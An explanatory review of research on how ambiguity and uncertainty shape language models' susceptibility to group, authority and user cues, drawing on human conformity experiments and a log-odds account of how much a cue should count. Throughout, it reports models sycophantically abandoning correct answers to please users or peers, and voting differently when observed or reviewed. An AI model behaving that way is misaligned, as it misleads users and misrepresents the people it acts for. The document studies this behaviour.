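# How task ambiguity affects language models' susceptibility to framing, authority, recency and consensus cues

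## Cues, framing and three kinds of ambiguity

People use large language models, which are computer programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, to answer questions and, increasingly, to make judgments, such as whether a post breaks a website's rules, which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms, or which of two essays is better. Even if the facts stay the same, a model's answer may change when somebody rewords the question, or when the prompt (the text the model receives) mentions that an expert, a majority or a newer source supports a different answer. One hypothesis is that these changes matter most when the right answer is uncertain, disputed or nonexistent. Psychologists have studied a similar hypothesis about people since the 1930s.

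*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from content moderation in which a rater, human or machine, must decide whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no. A Dutch rater may know the word as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Suppose a model answers no, then switches to yes when someone repeats the question and adds that a specialist in online abuse considers the sentence derogatory.

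The added line is a cue, meaning information about who holds an answer, how many hold it, or when or in what order they gave it, without new evidence on the question. The specialist gave no reasons. If the line had mentioned the word's wartime history, it would have contained evidence, and the changed answer would not seem odd. Framing changes the wording or presentation but leaves the relevant facts the same, such as asking whether the site should keep the post instead of whether it should remove it, or describing one medical outcome as lives saved or as lives lost. Susceptibility is how much a cue or frame changes a model's answer, compared with its answer to the same question without it. One common measure is the switch rate, the share of trials in which a model replaces its first answer with the suggested one.

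A cue can deserve some weight even without supporting reasons. Specialists in online abuse presumably recognise slurs more often than other people do, so a reader who knows no Dutch slang has grounds to move toward a specialist's view, though deciding how far to move is harder.

### Uncertain models, divided people and missing facts

The word "ambiguity" covers three ways the Cheesehead question could be hard. Model uncertainty is how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly with no cue. Models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A contested question is one on which competent people disagree after seeing the same evidence. A question has missing information when it lacks facts that would settle it.

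These conditions can easily occur separately. A model might answer no all hundred times it is asked the Cheesehead question, perhaps because its training text contained far more about American football than about Dutch slang. The model would show no uncertainty, even though the question divides American and Dutch raters. Conversely, a model may split evenly between different answers to a sum that every competent person works out the same way.

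Missing information accounts for part of the raters' disagreement. If they learn that one Packers fan wrote the sentence to another, they have little left to disagree about. If they learn instead that the writer was teasing a Dutch colleague about his nationality, they may still disagree, even with the same facts, about when teasing becomes derogatory. Guerdan and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call an instruction ambiguous, in a narrower sense, when it gives too little information to identify one interpretation, and vague when it leaves unclear where to draw the line. Either condition can leave an item with more than one correct response. Extra context can resolve doubt about what the writer meant, but a disagreement about the standard will remain unless the standard is defined more precisely.

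Model uncertainty is the easiest of these to measure, because the measurement requires nothing but the model. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, ran the same multiple-choice question through a model 50 or 100 times and counted how often each answer appeared. From those counts they computed the entropy, a measure of spread in bits. If p(a) is the share of runs that give answer a, then

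H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where the sum runs over all the answers. If every run gives the same answer, H is zero. For a 50/50 split between two answers it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. For a 90/10 split it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. With more answers in play the figure can pass one: four equally common answers give 2 bits.

A model can show zero entropy across 100 runs without being certain. If it would give some other answer on 3% of runs, it has about a one in twenty chance of never giving that answer in 100. Entropy also doesn't indicate why answers vary. Guo and colleagues interpret it as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in a model's knowledge or ability that better training could close, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself and can't be reduced. That interpretation is reasonable for exam questions with an answer key, but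 less reasonable for the Cheesehead sentence, where a 50/50 split would give an entropy of 1 bit whether the model didn't know the Dutch slang or understood both readings well. A model's stated confidence is a separate measure, and its calibration (the match between stated confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are correct) has to be tested separately.

### Experiments on human conformity

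The hypothesis about models draws on research on people. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, Sherif (1935) used a task that gave people nothing to check their answers against. A small, stationary point of light appears to move in a completely dark room. Sherif noted that observers can see nothing else by which to locate the light, and that it appears to move even to people who know it is still.

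Sherif asked 19 men to estimate, 100 times each, how far the light had moved. Each man settled into his own range, and their median estimates ran from 0.36 inches to 9.62 inches. Another 40 men gave estimates aloud in groups of two or three. Those who had started alone moved closer to each other's estimates in the group. In one pair, the gap between the two medians shrank from 6.81 inches to 0.34 inches over three group sessions. Those who started in a group agreed almost at once, and mostly kept to the group's standard when they later made estimates alone. Only about a quarter of the participants thought the others had influenced them.

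A single authority could have a similar effect. Sherif (1937), in *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, described people whose estimates of distance centred on about three inches. When the experimenter remarked that they were underestimating, their estimates tended to shift to around five or six inches.

However, Sherif did not test the same groups on a task with a clear answer. His results therefore show that people influence one another under uncertainty, but not whether uncertainty increased the influence.

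*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) tested male students on a task with a clear answer. They had to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. For 123 of them, everyone else in the room worked for the experimenter and, on 12 of the 18 comparisons, unanimously named a line that was off by between ¾ of an inch and 1¾ inches. These students had an error rate of 36.8%, compared with 0.7% for the 37 students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's.

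So people can yield to others on a question that they find easy when alone. Of Asch's subjects, 24% never erred, and 27% made eight or more errors out of twelve. The error rate also varied by trial, from 17.1% to 54.5%. It was highest when the majority matched an 8-inch line with one of 6¾ inches, the smallest mismatch in the series relative to the length of the line. This hints that difficulty matters, but the trials also differed in other ways. The overall error rate of 36.8% may not hold in other periods either. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, gathered 133 studies of this type from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s.

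*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two reasons a person might endorse a line that is visibly too short. Under informational influence, a person accepts what others say as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, a person conforms to other people's positive expectations, and can do so without believing what they say.

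Their experiment, with 101 students, varied Asch's task. In some sessions the student sat with three confederates. In others the students sat behind partitions and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' answers. Errors in the majority's direction over two series of trials averaged 7.08 with the confederates present and 5.92 behind the partitions. Embarrassment in front of others does not readily explain the many errors that remained. When the experimenters offered theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, the average behind the partitions rose to 12.47, although the lines were just as easy to judge.

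Deutsch and Gerard also tested uncertainty directly. In one series the lines stayed in view, and in the other the experimenters removed them before anyone answered, so students had to answer from memory. Students made an average of 2.20 socially influenced errors with the lines in view and 2.60 from memory. The effect was statistically reliable and in the predicted direction, but small compared with the effect of the theatre tickets. The effect also depended on procedure. When students in the face-to-face sessions first wrote their own judgment on a signed sheet for the experimenter, total errors fell from 7.08 to 2.52 and the gap between seen and remembered lines narrowed. Recording a first answer before presenting a cue is therefore a somewhat different test from presenting the question and the cue together.

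In the same paper, Deutsch and Gerard proposed that people become more open to influence as they doubt their own judgment, but less open to informational influence as they doubt the judgment of others. Someone who sees that a question is hard for everyone has no reason to trust the others' answers more than his own. Deutsch and Gerard acknowledged that they had no data on the second proposal. It still matters a great deal for contested questions because it identifies a gap in the simple version of the hypothesis. Whatever makes a question hard for the person answering may make it hard for the expert too.

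Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, tested how the importance of being right affects conformity. In their eyewitness task, participants heard confederates give wrong answers. A reward for accuracy reduced conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. This reversal would make sense if people who want to be accurate rely on their own eyes when they can see clearly and on other people when they cannot. On that reading, conformity on a hard task is a reasonable attempt to be right that fails because the confederates are wrong.

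It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. A model has no acquaintances to disappoint, but developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and this may build in a tendency to agree that looks from the outside like normative influence. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong and colleagues (2025) apply the two terms to models and treat excessive weight on other people's answers as a possible sign of normative influence. This requires a standard for how much weight would be correct.

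### How far a cue should move an answer

The log-odds of an answer is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its alternative, ln(p/(1−p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and 95% has log-odds of ln(19), or 2.944. This scale is convenient because, under Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, a new and independent piece of evidence shifts the log-odds by the same amount, whatever the starting probability.

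A cue that is right 70% of the time, whichever of two answers is correct, adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 to the log-odds of the answer it supports. Someone who starts at 50% moves from log-odds of 0 to 0.847, or 70%. Someone who is 95% sure of one answer and meets the same cue in favour of the other moves from 2.944 to 2.097, which is still 89%. The table extends the example to other starting points and gives the entropy of a model whose repeated answers split in the same proportions.

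| Probability of first answer | Entropy (bits) | Probability after an opposing 70% cue | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 30% | 20 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 50% | 20 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 63% | 17 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 79% | 11 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 89% | 6 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 98% | 1 |

The cue has the same weight in every row, but its effect on answers is very uneven. A model that always gave its more probable answer would switch if its initial confidence was below 70% and keep its answer if it was above. Counting switches would show many among the uncertain cases and none among the confident ones, even though the model treated the cue perfectly. A higher switch rate under uncertainty therefore does not by itself show that a model relies more on the cue, let alone that it relies on it irrationally.

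Switch rates can also miss large shifts. Suppose the opposing cue lowers a model's probability for its preferred answer from 95% to 60%. The model still prefers the same answer, so no switch is counted, but its log-odds have fallen by 2.539, three times what the cue was worth.

A model's answer can change by chance when a question is repeated. If its answers split 50/50, two independent runs without any cue will disagree half the time. At 90/10, they will disagree 18% of the time. An experiment that compares one answer before the cue with one after it will therefore count some chance changes as influence, and will count more of them when the model is less certain. Researchers can correct for this by also repeating the question without the cue and subtracting that rate of disagreement from the rate with the cue.

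All of this takes the cue's reliability as given, but the doubt that Deutsch and Gerard raised about other people's judgment applies here too. If experts are right 70% of the time on ordinary posts and only 55% of the time on borderline ones, then an expert's opinion on a borderline post should move a 50% belief no further than 55%. A model that moves to 70% gives the opinion about four times its proper weight. Independence also matters, because five advisers who all copied a sixth provide about as much evidence as the sixth alone. On a contested question, there may be no agreed fact for the expert to be right about, and then the 70% has no clear meaning. Framing is simpler because a frame that leaves the relevant facts unchanged deserves no weight, so any consistent shift it causes is an error, even if it is too small to change the answer.

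For every kind of cue or frame, researchers therefore need to test separately whether it changes more answers as ambiguity increases, beyond the changes that occur without it, and whether the model gives it more weight than it deserves. They can test the first by counting answers with and without the cue at several levels of ambiguity. To test the second, they also need to know how reliable the cue is. An experimenter can set this reliability in advance, as Zhong and colleagues did by telling models how often each adviser was right and treating a weight of one as correct. The reliability of a real specialist's opinion on a borderline post may be unknown.

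## When other participants all give the same answer

Asch showed that people sometimes give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line when everyone else in their group has given it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, adapted his experiment by using written questions instead of lines and dialogue instead of confederates. They told a model that it was one of several participants in an experiment, gave it a question, listed answers they had written for the earlier participants, and asked for its own answer. For example, Participants 1 to 6 might all have chosen B, with the model as Participant 7. The researchers varied the number of earlier answers from one to nine.

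Zhu and colleagues tested small Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models on six sets of questions. Four sets had correct answers: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), CommonsenseQA, PopQA (open-ended questions about facts) and an object-counting task. The other two, Politiscale and OpinionsQA, asked for political and social opinions. Each model first answered alone. From the first four sets, the researchers then kept only the questions the model had answered correctly, and had the other participants agree on a wrong answer. They kept every opinion question and had the other participants agree on a stance that differed from the model's.

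Every model conformed to some extent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct conformed more as the group grew, on both factual and opinion questions. When the participants instead gave randomly chosen wrong answers to MMLU questions, adding more participants barely changed the model's accuracy, so the dialogue format alone does not explain the effect. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, conformed less than the same models without that training. This is weak evidence against the idea that models follow a group because they are trained to please people.

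### Difficulty, confidence and opinion

Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct tended to follow the group more often in subjects where it was less accurate on its own, with a correlation of −0.777 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 MMLU subjects. They also compared questions on which a model never conformed, whatever the size of the group, with those on which it conformed at least once. Models had assigned lower probabilities to their initial answers on the questions where they later conformed (p < 0.001).

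Both results fit the hypothesis that uncertainty increases influence, but difficulty, low confidence and being a matter of opinion are different variables. Difficulty is how often a model gets such questions wrong. Confidence is how strongly it favours one answer, right or wrong. A question is a matter of opinion if it has no correct answer. A model can be confident in a wrong answer to a hard question, and it can answer consistently on a question that divides people, as with the Cheesehead sentence.

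Keeping only correct answers does not separate difficulty from uncertainty either. Suppose a model either knows the answer to a four-option question or guesses at random. In a subject where it scores 40%, it knows 20% of the answers and guesses another 20% correctly, so half of its correct answers are lucky guesses. In a subject where it scores 85%, only about 6% of its correct answers are lucky guesses. A model that sensibly followed the group only when it was guessing would therefore produce a strong correlation between difficulty and conformity.

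Later work supports the link with difficulty more clearly than the link with confidence. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 models on nine tasks and also found that models conformed less on tasks they were better at. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, examined how well a model's initial confidence predicts which correct answers it will abandon. Confidence distinguishes a randomly chosen question where the model changed its answer from one where it did not about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even when a model had given its correct answer a probability above 99%, repeating a wrong answer six times changed the model's answer in 52% to 70% of cases. Zhu and colleagues' significant difference is compatible with this, because two groups of questions can differ reliably on average and still overlap a great deal.

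A factorial experiment also complicates the link with difficulty. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small models answer 2,500 questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers and asked again. In the baseline, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers in the baseline and 62.9% when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers in the baseline and 51.5% when all six peers were right.

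Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. They acknowledge that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which may limit how much its peers can help. In three of the four models, unanimous peers changed fewer answers on these questions than on those the model first got right, the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty by itself made models more open to a group. One possible reason is that a model that gets a question wrong often strongly favors one wrong answer instead of being split between several. Susceptibility also varied much more between models than between the two kinds of question. With unanimous peers, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers, while Gemma-2-9B gave up only 18.4%.

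It is even harder to tell whether opinion questions increase conformity. Zhu and colleagues removed the factual questions that a model had answered wrongly, presumably including many it was unsure about, but removed no opinion questions. The two groups are therefore not comparable, and this selection alone could explain a higher rate of conformity on opinions.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) uses a test called BenchForm, which contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions from 13 tasks. Six tasks require logic or analysis. The other seven concern language and context, and Weng and colleagues describe these as having more subjective elements. When six participants gave the same wrong answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of about 16 percentage points in each group of tasks, but the drop varied widely between individual tasks. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 34.0%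 on recommending films and from 65.0% to 29.4% on predicting how a typical person would judge the cause of an event, but only from 99.7% to 99.0% on working out when somebody was free during a day.

GPT-4o's accuracy seems to fall on matters of taste and human judgment and hold up on logic, but Llama 3.1-405B, the largest model tested, showed a different pattern. Its accuracy did not fall on either of the tasks where GPT-4o's fell furthest, and its largest drop, from 53.2% to 32.3%, was on logic puzzles about who is lying. All 13 tasks have answer keys, so even the film recommendations are only a rough substitute for questions on which informed people disagree.

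### How much a majority should count

BenchForm also varies the size of the majority. In one version, the other participants answer five earlier questions correctly before agreeing on a wrong answer to the sixth. GPT-4o abandoned 37.9% of its correct answers when all six participants agreed on the wrong one, and 17.3% when three did and the other three gave the correct answer. These two conditions differ in support for the correct answer as well as in the size of the majority. Weng and colleagues report a larger fall for Llama3-70B, from 69.9% to 32.6%, in a version where the participants start out wrong and end up right, so those figures measure how often the model rejected a correct majority.

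A larger majority can deserve more weight. Suppose a question has two possible answers and six participants, judging independently, are each right 70% of the time. Each adds 0.847 to the log-odds of the answer they share, or 5.08 in total. Someone who was 99% sure of the other answer starts with log-odds of 4.60 in its favour, and should end up only 38% sure of it. If the participants are each right only 55% of the time, the same person should remain about 97% sure. If one participant is right 70% of the time and the other five copied that participant's answer, the person should remain about 98% sure. The experiments by Zhu, Weng and Qu and their colleagues did not tell models how reliable each participant was or whether the participants had judged independently, so the switch rates alone cannot show that the models gave the group too much weight.

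Hu and Qu's main experiment gives better grounds for suspicion, because it tested the models with and without a group. Six small models answered a question, read six lines asserting a wrong answer, and answered again. Models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers when the lines said only "The answer is B", and 57.4% when the lines began "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on. When simply asked to double-check, they abandoned 10.3%. A model that treated the lines as six people's judgments should presumably change its answer more often for six people than for one anonymous sentence repeated six times, but these models changed theirs less often.

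The presence of an answer in the prompt seems to matter more than its repetition. In a smaller test with two models, a single anonymous line changed 91.6% of correct answers and six identical lines changed 74.7%. One named speaker changed 51.3%, and six different speakers changed 62.7%. The number of speakers therefore had some effect, but an assertion with no speaker had a larger one. Conformity experiments that lack a condition without speakers may attribute to the group an effect that comes mostly from putting an answer in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues reduced conformity considerably by replacing the list of answers with one sentence from the organiser, saying that all earlier participants had chosen B. The sentence gives the same information about the group, so a model that used that information consistently would have responded the same way to both.

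Qu and colleagues tested status alongside agreement by giving one of the six peers a role such as "team leader" or "research director". When all the peers were wrong, the label raised the share of correct answers that models abandoned from 62.9% to 65.0%. In the baseline condition, where the peers disagreed, it raised the share from 15.6% to 20.6%. Both increases were much smaller than the effect of agreement.

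Asking models to reason before they answer makes them less likely to follow a majority, but no better at distinguishing a correct majority from a wrong one. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, it cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, it cut the share of correct answers that models abandoned when the majority was wrong, from 63.9% to 36.5%. But it also cut the share of wrong answers that they corrected when the majority was right, from 52.7% to 32.5%.

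### Votes on a matter of taste

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had a language model vote on whether a group of 20 should display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no correct answer. Before the vote, they assigned the model a private preference, say for the apple, and told it that other participants whom it had asked informally preferred the banana. They ran each condition 120 times, swapped the fruits to cancel out any general leaning toward one of them, and counted the votes for the other participants' choice.

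They wanted to separate the two kinds of influence that Deutsch and Gerard had described. Four of the six models followed the peers more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. Five did so more often when told that the vote would count in their performance review than when told that it would not. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but reacted strongly to the review. Five models also followed the peers more often if the peers had inspected the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, which gives the peers' opinion some value as information.

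Whether a vote for the banana is an error depends on the purpose of the vote. The prompt gave the model its preference, so the model did not go against a taste of its own. If the aim is to please the people who use the room, two of them liking bananas is evidence about the best choice, and a voter who slightly prefers apples could reasonably give way. That reason applies equally to a secret ballot, so the additional votes for the banana under a named ballot need another explanation, such as avoiding friction. Avoiding friction may be a perfectly good reason for a person who has to keep working with the others, and a performance review would give them a stronger reason to go along.

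The same behaviour is an error when the task rules such reasons out. If a model votes on behalf of an absent colleague who prefers apples, and chooses the banana because the others can see its ballot, it has misrepresented her. A model that moderates posts should give the same verdict on the Cheesehead sentence whether or not other moderators will see who gave it. Researchers can detect this kind of error without knowing the correct verdict by comparing two conditions that differ in something irrelevant to the task, although the comparison doesn't show which verdict was better.

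This standard also applies to Zhu and colleagues' opinion questions. A model that changes its stance on a political issue after reading six answers from other participants has not made a factual mistake. The change may even be appropriate if the user wanted to know what most participants thought, but it is a fault if the user wanted the model's own assessment of the arguments, because the participants offered none.

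### One participant who disagrees

Soffer and colleagues note that in Asch's early experiments, a single ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In a variant that Zhu and colleagues call the devil's advocate, one extra participant gives a different wrong answer. This clearly reduced conformity on MMLU in Gemma 2 and Llama 3. It had less effect on Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed less to begin with.

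When Zhu and colleagues tested the devil's advocate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it worked about as well on the opinion questions in OpinionsQA as on factual questions. In people, by contrast, Allen and Levine found in 1969 that dissent reduced conformity less on opinions than on facts. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models may treat opinions much like facts because they learned both from text in the same way. Hu and Qu's results suggest another explanation. If a model responds mainly to the answers in its prompt and not to the people who supposedly gave them, a second answer may weaken the influence of the first on any type of question.

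Later experiments on questions with correct answers suggest that a dissenting peer does not reliably reduce conformity. Soffer and colleagues gave models the answers of seven peers and labelled each peer as belonging to the model's own group or another one, for example as an AI assistant or a human. When all seven belonged to the model's group and agreed on a wrong answer, models followed them 16.7% of the time. The rate was almost the same, 16.4%, when one of the seven gave the correct answer, and rose to 21.4% when that peer came from the other group. Weng and colleagues also found an increase with Llama 3.1-405B, which abandoned 15.3% of its correct answers when six previously reliable participants agreed on a wrong one, and 29.7% when one of the six gave the correct answer instead. Neither experiment included questions without a correct answer, so the evidence that dissent helps on matters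 of opinion comes from one small model and one set of questions.

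## When a user suggests a different answer

In ordinary use, the suggestion to change an answer usually comes from one user, not a group. Models often accept it even when their first answer was correct. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Many trace it to the training stage in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. Guo and colleagues suspected that a model may also accept whatever answer the user offers because it has no firm answer of its own.

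They tested this with a procedure called MUSE, short for Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation. The researchers asked a model the same ten-option exam question 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, and computed the entropy of its answers. They then reduced the options to the correct answer and three randomly chosen wrong ones, and the model picked one of the four. Next they showed it another randomly chosen wrong answer with the words "Consider this alternative option", and asked it to re-evaluate the question and choose between its original answer and the new one. Choosing the new option counted as a switch, whether or not the original answer was correct. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

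The seven models were GPT-5.4 and six that anyone can download: Llama 3.3 70B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Qwen 2.5 32B, Granite 4.1 30B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral 3.2 Small 24B. The questions came from two difficult tests. MedXpertQA supplied 921 on medical diagnosis and 631 on treatment, and MMLU-Pro supplied 844 on economics and 789 on business. GPT-5.4 answered only 300 questions from each set, to limit costs. The table gives switch rates, first for questions with zero entropy and then for those with entropy above zero.

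| Questions | Average of seven models | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.4 | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 29.0% → 39.6% | 24.9% → 48.2% | 16.6% → 18.1% | 10.4% → 14.8% |
| Treatment | 24.5% → 35.1% | 24.3% → 54.5% | 9.8% → 16.3% | 10.9% → 11.0% |
| Economics | 10.1% → 37.6% | 7.0% → 77.2% | 5.5% → 21.9% | 5.6% → 12.4% |
| Business | 16.2% → 29.9% | 10.0% → 53.6% | 13.9% → 29.9% | 4.9% → 4.6% |

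The average switch rate rose with uncertainty on all four sets, but the size of the increase varied widely between models, and Olmo's rate on business did not rise at all. The most striking result, Llama's jump on economics from 7.0% to 77.2%, rests on few questions. Llama's switch rate over all economics questions was 9.9%, which implies that only about 4% of them, or some 35 questions, had entropy above zero. GPT-5.4 rose from 5.5% to 21.9% on economics, where it was uncertain on only about 30 questions.

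Uncertainty predicted well which economics questions Llama would switch on, but Llama was so rarely uncertain about economics that roughly two-thirds of its switches came on questions with zero entropy. Uncertainty also does not explain why some models switch more than others. Gemma had zero entropy on about nine in ten diagnosis questions but switched on 41.0% of them all, while Olmo was uncertain on roughly 60% and switched on 13.1%.

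### Plausible suggestions and authoritative wording

Most of the randomly chosen suggestions were options that the model had rarely or never picked. To test more tempting ones, Guo and colleagues ranked the nine wrong options by how often the model had chosen each. In one version, the model first chose among the correct answer and the second, third and fourth most popular wrong options, and they then suggested the most popular one. In another, they took the wrong options for the first choice from the bottom of the ranking and suggested the least popular one.

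Models generally switched more often to the most popular option, whether or not entropy was zero. At zero entropy, they switched to the least popular options about as often as to random ones, presumably because most random options were just as implausible. As entropy increased, GPT-5.4's switch rate rose early and then levelled off for popular options, but rose mainly at high entropy for unpopular ones.

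Some of the extra switching may be sensible, since a model should more readily accept an option to which it already gives a fairly high probability. But the design also exaggerates the extra switching. If a model's top choice among all ten options is wrong, it is also the model's top wrong choice, so the researchers leave it out of the first question and then suggest it. A model that switches is returning to the answer it gave when it could see all ten options. Plausibility mattered less in Hu and Qu's experiment, which avoided this problem by first showing models every option. Repeating the most plausible wrong answer overturned 66.5% of correct answers, compared with 60.7% for a random wrong answer and 15.2% for a letter that matched no option.

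Guo and colleagues also varied the wording of the user's suggestion. In the assertive version, the user said they believed the new option was correct. In the authoritative version, the user said that the attending physician, or a panel of senior economists, had just reviewed the question and suggested it. Models generally switched more often when the wording was stronger. On economics questions, stronger wording made Mistral and Qwen switch much more often at every level of uncertainty, but affected GPT-5.4 mainly when it was uncertain. Olmo's switch rate rose at zero entropy and also increased more steeply with uncertainty.

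It may matter that this expert had looked at the same question the model was asked. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), users who gave a wrong opinion described their level as beginner, intermediate or advanced. Models agreed with the wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and the stated level changed the rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model.

The figures in the table come from the neutral wording, in which the user expresses no opinion. A request to reconsider may hint at one, but a model that switches is not agreeing with any view the user has stated. The mention of a new answer could be enough to make it switch. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the answer a user mentions from the stance the user takes. In short-answer questions, mentioning an answer changed many of the models' answers, whether or not the user also said that the model was wrong. Asking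 again or agreeing with the model almost never led it to correct a mistake.

### How certain is a model with zero entropy?

Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" because they treat the model as absolutely certain. But identical answers do not rule out doubt, and GPT-5.4 needed only 50 of them for a question to count as zero-entropy. That group may include questions on which it has a 94% chance of giving the same answer and others on which the chance is 99.99%. The group with nonzero entropy is also mixed, since one stray answer in 100 gives an entropy of 0.08 bits and puts a question in the same group as an even split. Two models can therefore have different switch rates "under uncertainty" just because one of them had more even splits.

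Entropy also measures how probability is spread over all the options, whereas whether the model switches depends on how strongly it prefers its own answer to the suggested one. A model that splits its probability between the correct diagnosis and one wrong one has high entropy, but a randomly chosen suggestion will be that wrong diagnosis only one time in nine. The other eight times, the suggestion is a diagnosis to which the model gave little probability.

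The certain and uncertain sets also contain different questions. The uncertain ones are probably harder, and may need calculations that a model cannot do well without writing them down. Any of these differences could make a new option more attractive. A useful control, which MUSE lacks, would be to show all five options from the start without recommending the fifth, and count how often the model chose it.

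Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did include a control. They gave eleven commercial models 240 short moral accounts and asked each model 21 times per account whether the action was wrong or acceptable. They then showed the model one of its own answers, added a line in which the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict, and asked again. The control removed only that line. Across ten of the models combined, the line's effect, after subtracting the control, was 39.7 percentage points larger on accounts where the model's own verdicts had been substantially divided than on those where all 21 had agreed. The link between a model's uncertainty and the effect of the user's suggestion therefore remains after subtracting the changes that occur without the suggestion.

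However, models also changed their verdicts on accounts where their repeated verdicts had been unanimous. In the three models that the user's opinion moved most, about half of the total effect came from these accounts. In one account, a narrator poured water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times and kept that verdict in the control, but changed it to "wrong" when the user disagreed. Huang and Zhang point out that 21 identical verdicts are still compatible with a 13% chance of the other verdict, but such hidden uncertainty seems unlikely to explain all of the switches.

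Probabilities read directly from a model give a finer measure than repeated answers. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured them in small open models and challenged each answer without suggesting another. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had given at least 90% probability, and OLMo-2 7B abandoned 12.8%. The format of the reply also had a large effect. OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer when it had to respond immediately with a letter, as the models in MUSE did, but it abandoned 19.7% of its correct answers when it could write a full reply first.

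The suggested option in MUSE was never correct, so a switch either lost a correct answer or replaced one wrong answer with another. A model that accepts any suggestion when unsure would therefore look the same as one that accepts only suggestions it judges to be correct but misjudged these. Distinguishing the two requires including some correct suggestions, which would also show whether revision improves accuracy.

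### One tendency or two

Guo and colleagues call conformity at zero entropy pure sycophancy and attribute it to training on human ratings. They call conformity above zero entropy uncertainty-driven and attribute it to gaps in a model's knowledge. They compare the two types with normative and informational influence, and conclude that standard tests overestimate sycophancy because they count both. For Mistral on economics, the overall switch rate was 19.8%, compared with 13.5% at zero entropy.

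A single tendency could produce both rates, though, because a suggestion that always has the same influence will change a model's answer more often when the model is less confident in it. Even if that influence came entirely from sycophancy, MUSE would still classify the switches on uncertain questions as driven by uncertainty.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separately measured how much a suggestion sways a model and how firmly the model holds its answer. They took 13 saved versions of open models, from before and after the later stages of training, and sorted the questions each answered correctly into five groups by how strongly it preferred the correct answer to a particular wrong one. Then they put "I think the answer is" and the wrong option's letter in front of each question. Models switched far more often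 in the groups where the initial preference was weak. The suggestion's effect on the log-odds between the two answers varied at most two- or threefold across groups, while the initial preference varied several-fold. The difference in switching therefore came mostly from how firmly the model held its answer, and much less from how much weight it gave the suggestion.

When the same sentence came after the model had answered, the post-trained versions switched on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when it came first. Versions of OLMo-2 switched on every question in the group with the strongest preference, and Llama-3.1 Instruct on nearly every one. Only Qwen2.5 Instruct became much more resistant as its preference grew, switching on about a quarter of that group. Yao and colleagues describe switching regardless of preference strength as compliance, because a model that was weighing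 evidence should switch less when it is more certain. MUSE also suggests an option after a first answer but found much lower rates at zero entropy, possibly because it used mostly larger models or because it asked them to compare two options.

The claim that switching at zero entropy comes from training on human ratings is also doubtful. Guo and colleagues tested only models that had finished such training, and they acknowledge that these still need to be compared with earlier versions. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for three open model families in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. The base models, which had learned only to predict text, already abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers to mathematical and medical questions when a user argued against them. The finished models abandoned 43% to 68%. Agreement with users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language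 research instead rose from about 72% in the base models to between 92% and 94% in the finished ones, where 50% would be neutral. Most of that rise came before or after the training on human preferences.

Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their answers when the user only said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and that later training made them more likely to yield. The users in Yang and colleagues' test also offered arguments and citations, so both results can be true. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 open models through training. Most already yielded on moral questions before the later stages, which then made some models yield more and others less.

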